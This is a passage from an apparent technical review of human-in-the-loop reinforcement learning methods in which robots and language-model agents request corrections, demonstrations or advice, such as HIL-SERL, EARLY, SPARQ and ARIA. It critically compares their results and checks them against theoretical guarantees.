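HIL-SERL did far worse here than in its own paper, where it reached 100%, and the two older methods ranked in the opposite order. The tasks and robots were different, and HIL-SERL's original runs took one to six hours, so shorter training may explain part of the gap. The reported margins of error cover variation between batches of tests but not between training runs, so we can't tell how much the results depended on a lucky run. Together, the two papers are good evidence that corrections can work within an hour or two, but they don't establish how reliably any one method will work in another laboratory.

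In tests that removed one component at a time, the value reference seemed to matter most. Removing it reduced success on the cable task from 95% to 46.7%. Removing the fence lowered success on the same task by 18.3 percentage points but raised success on the gear task to 100%, so the fence can also hurt performance. In another cable test, a robot that kept imitating people while inside the fence had reached 45% success after 70 minutes, compared with 90% without that imitation. One successful run by the robot took 57 steps, while the quickest of the 20 human demonstrations took 61.

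Corrections have also improved robots that start with broader skills. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) uses a method called RECAP to train a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robot makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes while people correct some of its mistakes. RECAP roughly halved the number of failures and, on some of the harder tasks, more than doubled the number completed per hour.

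RECAP estimates the advantage of each recorded action, marks the action as good or bad, and trains a network to produce actions that match a given mark. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, uses for comparison a version of this method that marks the top 30% of moments as good. RECAP alternates between training on a batch of data and collecting more, whereas HIL-SERL updates its policy while the robot is working.

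### Asking for a whole demonstration

In all these experiments, a person has to watch the robot constantly, which isn't necessary when the agent asks for help. *Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2024) describes EARLY, a method in which the agent chooses a starting position and asks the teacher for a complete demonstration from there.

After each episode, the agent averages the size of its prediction errors along the way. For each step this error is

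r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which is close to the term in brackets in the Q-learning rule. The agent compares the average with those of its last 20 or so episodes. If the latest episode is among the most uncertain (the top 35% to 55%, depending on the task), it requests a demonstration from the starting position with the largest average error in that period. It may do this 60 times.

This rule is relative, so an agent that has nearly mastered the task will still find some recent episodes more uncertain than others and keep asking until the 60 requests run out. In a highly random task, prediction errors would also stay large wherever outcomes vary most, even if the agent had nothing left to learn there.

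Hou and colleagues first used a path-planning program as the teacher. The agent had to steer to a goal without hitting obstacles, and each version of the agent received either 60 demonstrations or as many demonstrated steps as those would contain. On the easiest of three tasks, EARLY matched the expert after about 40,000 steps. An agent that received all its demonstrations in advance, starting from random positions, took 97,000 steps, and one that asked for a few steps of help in the middle of an episode took 80,000. Only EARLY reached the expert's level on the two harder tasks within 100,000 steps.

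The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of asking, because EARLY trains its policy with soft actor-critic while the agent given demonstrations in advance uses an older algorithm, DDPG. A fairer test would compare EARLY with an agent that uses the same learning algorithm and gets the same number of demonstrations, chosen at random.

### What people make of the questions

Eighteen people then replaced the planning program as teachers on the easiest task. Each used a joystick to teach with all three methods, in varying order. With EARLY, the agents learned in about 54,000 steps on average, compared with 93,000 when people chose the starting positions themselves and 69,000 when the agent asked for help mid-episode.

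Teaching with EARLY also took people less time: 46% of the time they needed when choosing their own demonstrations, and 28% of the time they needed to answer questions mid-episode. Mid-episode questions are slow because the system has to go back a few moments each time so that the person can see what is happening.

On a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated EARLY's mental demand at 4.6 on average, compared with 9.1 for choosing demonstrations themselves and 8.3 for helping in mid-episode. Deciding what to teach seems to be tiring in itself, and with EARLY the agent made that decision. No other measure of workload differed significantly, though on average people felt somewhat more time pressure with EARLY than when they taught at their own pace.

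The participants disagreed about what a good set of demonstrations looks like. Nine spread their starting positions evenly, two chose at random, and three began evenly and then switched to choosing at random. The other four looked for critical positions, such as those with several equally good routes. Their choices could differ greatly from what the agent asked for. All 18 had at least some experience of machine learning, so people without it might choose worse examples or find the agent's requests harder to understand.

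### Asking when progress stops

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) have the agent decide when to ask by monitoring its progress instead of its uncertainty. The agent asks the teacher for its next action when its results get worse by more than a set amount or haven't improved for a set number of steps. It has a limited number of questions and must wait for a while after each one. Each question also slightly reduces its reward.

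This method, SPARQ, was tested on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a cube. The teacher was a program, although the paper's title includes the word "human". The table gives the results after 50,000 steps.

| When the agent asks | Success | Share of question budget used | Questions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stops (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |
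| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |

SPARQ and random asking both needed half as many questions as constant asking. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute random asking's equal savings to the task being so simple that help is useful almost anywhere. They also report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking, but they leave a test over many training runs to future work, so this difference could be due to chance. The experiment supports asking less often, but gives little reason to prefer SPARQ's rule.

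They also state that their reward follows the principles of potential-based shaping and so leaves the best policy unchanged. The formula adds the teacher's feedback, multiplied by a constant, and subtracts a penalty for asking. Neither term has to be a difference of potentials, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

### A language model as the teacher

Language models can serve as teachers that are always available. In *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), a small control agent consults a language model when it is uncertain. The task is FrozenLake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. The agent has already learned its policy by reinforcement learning, and neither it nor the language model learns anything further.

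Before each move, the system runs the agent's network 100 times, switching off a random 20% of its units each time. It then adds two measures of uncertainty, one for how much the runs differ and one for how uncertain the choice of move is within each run. If the total exceeds a threshold, the language model receives a description of the nearby squares and the agent's proposed move, and chooses the move in the agent's place.

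The sum of the two measures equals the entropy of the average prediction, so the rule doesn't distinguish between ignorance and a close choice. If two routes are equally good and the agent picks either with probability ½, the sum is 0.69 however well it knows the map. Some thresholds were below 0.55, so an agent using them would ask even then. Clouse's uncertainty rule has the same weakness in mazes.

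Asking didn't help on new maps of the same size as those the agent trained on. On 8 × 8 maps, the agent reached the goal 79% of the time alone and no more often with any language model. It asked the smallest model questions on 59% of steps, but the answers almost never changed its move. Answers from a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, changed more moves and reduced the success rate to 71%.

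The gains came when an agent trained on 8 × 8 maps had to cross smaller ones:

| Map | Agent alone | With 7B model | With 32B model | With 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0% | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 × 5 | 1% | 0% | 87% | 86% |
| 6 × 6 | 0% | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 0% | 58% | 68% |

However, the agent asked at every step on these maps. It was useful that the agent correctly treated the whole map as unfamiliar, but this meant the language model made every decision. The results therefore test whether a large model can steer when given a poor suggestion, not whether the agent asks at the right times. Monteiro and colleagues argue that the agent and language model need to be combined, because language models alone did badly. However, the language models were tested alone on the larger maps, so a direct comparison would require them to cross the small maps without the agent's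 suggestion.

### Asking a person to think along

In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026), the agent is built on a language model, and the teacher is a person. The agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. It can fail because it doesn't know a rule (e.g. mining stone requires a pickaxe) or because it lacks a player's practical knowledge (e.g. digging down is the best way to find stone).

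An attempt at a subtask fails if it takes too many steps, and the agent asks for help after more than three failures in a row. This rule is fixed, but the researchers train a second language model to handle the conversation that follows. The model questions the person, asks for missing details and writes a corrected plan. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions that require several steps of reasoning, and its training included nothing about Minecraft.

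Ten people with experience of the game took part, each helping with 15 tasks. The table shows the results for the harder ones.

| Kind of help | Medium: success | Medium: human time | Hard: success | Hard: human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0 s | 10% | 0 s |
| Person reads the agent's log and advises | 86% | 81 s | 68% | 310 s |
| Trained model questions the person | 96% | 33 s | 82% | 79 s |

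On the hard tasks, 58 of the 72 points gained came from having a person available at all. The trained conversation added the other 14 and cut the person's time by about three quarters, to 6.3% of the total. This saving may matter more than the extra success if one person has to help many agents.

For making a stone pickaxe, one of the hard tasks, allowing the agent three failures before it asked, instead of one, reduced the person's share of the time from nearly 30% to about 10%. Above three, success fell sharply because the agent tended to get into situations from which it couldn't recover. The researchers chose three using two of their own test tasks, so it may not suit other tasks.

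### Learning when to pay a stronger model

In *Ask Your Advisor*, a controller named ARIA learns from experience when a question is worth asking, unlike a counter, which treats every failure alike. A cheap model carries out the task, and a stronger, more expensive model from the same family gives advice in words. Up to four times per task, ARIA can call the stronger model before a step, when progress stalls, or just before the cheap model submits its result.

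ARIA sorts every such moment into one of 24 situations, based on the stage of the task, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the stronger model has already given advice. For each situation, a table stores the average result of consulting the stronger model and of continuing alone. The result is 1 for a solved task or 0 for a failure, minus a penalty for each consultation from that point on. At the default setting, the penalties for consulting at every opportunity add up to about 0.1.

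The next table compares ways of choosing when to consult the teacher on 50 software repairs, with results averaged over three runs. The fixed rule follows Anthropic's published advice to do so near the start and end of a task and when work stalls.

| Who decides when to consult | Calls per task | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (cheap model alone) | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| The language model that coordinates the work | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
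| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| A fixed rule | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| ARIA | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Nobody (strong model does all the work) | – | 62.0% | $45.90 |

ARIA's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of random consultation with a similar number of calls, which is good evidence that timing matters here. Its lead over the fixed rule was smaller, about 10 extra successes in 150 attempts. More than half of ARIA's calls came just before the cheap model submitted its work. An agent that consulted at every opportunity succeeded in only 34% of attempts, probably because it used up its four calls early, as Torrey and Taylor's teacher did with its messages. With a limit of ten calls, that agent succeeded in about 55%, but it made nearly twice as many calls as ARIA.

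On customer-service tasks, ARIA raised success from 72.5% to 93.3% for about a third of the strong model's cost. On a mixed set of command-line tasks, it solved 34.7%, the same as the fixed rule and slightly less than constant consultation, but it cost less. A controller that distinguishes 24 situations can learn a pattern only if the tasks are similar.

The coordinating model could ask at any time but rarely did, and 77% of its requests came in the last third of a software repair. This fits the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured. ARIA avoids the problem by using visible evidence instead of the model's own confidence, but it can still miss trouble that produces no such evidence. In customer service, most mistakes don't produce an error message, so a rule that required one would rarely trigger a request.

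Even well-timed advice did not always help. In 58% of the software repairs that ARIA still failed, the main cause was that the cheap model received relevant advice but did not act on it. In most of the earlier theory, an answer is an action that the agent simply takes, but an agent given advice in words has to reason about it first.

### Where the theorems apply

All of these systems work in episodes, and a person, a script or a simulator restores the starting state each time. They therefore meet the most basic condition of Walsh and colleagues' protocol and of DAgger. The robot studies also come close to the case in which DAgger's bound is most useful, because a person can usually undo a mistake easily. EARLY's requests resemble Walsh and colleagues' traces, since the teacher demonstrates the task from a starting position where the agent recently had difficulty. But the researchers chose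 the limit of 60 demonstrations themselves, without a proof that 60 are enough.

HIL-SERL and ARIA mostly don't meet the conditions on the learner. Q-learning's convergence theorem requires a table of values and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, whereas HIL-SERL fits neural networks to camera images for an hour or two. HIL-SERL also maximises the output of a classifier that is sometimes wrong, so even a perfect learner might end up with a policy that the classifier scores as successful but that fails at the task. ARIA keeps a table, but each entry groups together many different moments, and what happens next depends on details the table leaves out, so the usual proofs for a finite MDP don't apply.

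The agents that ask when uncertain lack the reliable detector of unfamiliar states that Plaut and colleagues assume. Their teachers are also not always safe to follow, unlike Kosoy's advisor, which never enters a trap. In FrozenLake, the best language-model teacher failed to reach the goal on almost a third of the 7 × 7 maps.

Finally, several theorems guarantee that an agent asks less often as it learns. The robots trained with HIL-SERL eventually needed no corrections. The agents built on language models don't come to ask less often, because the answers go into the current task's instructions and don't change the model itself. A Minecraft agent that is told that stone requires a pickaxe may have to ask again in the next game. Making the agent fail more times before asking doesn't remove the need for help either. For the stone pickaxe, the person's time levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds per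 task as the researchers allowed more failures first.
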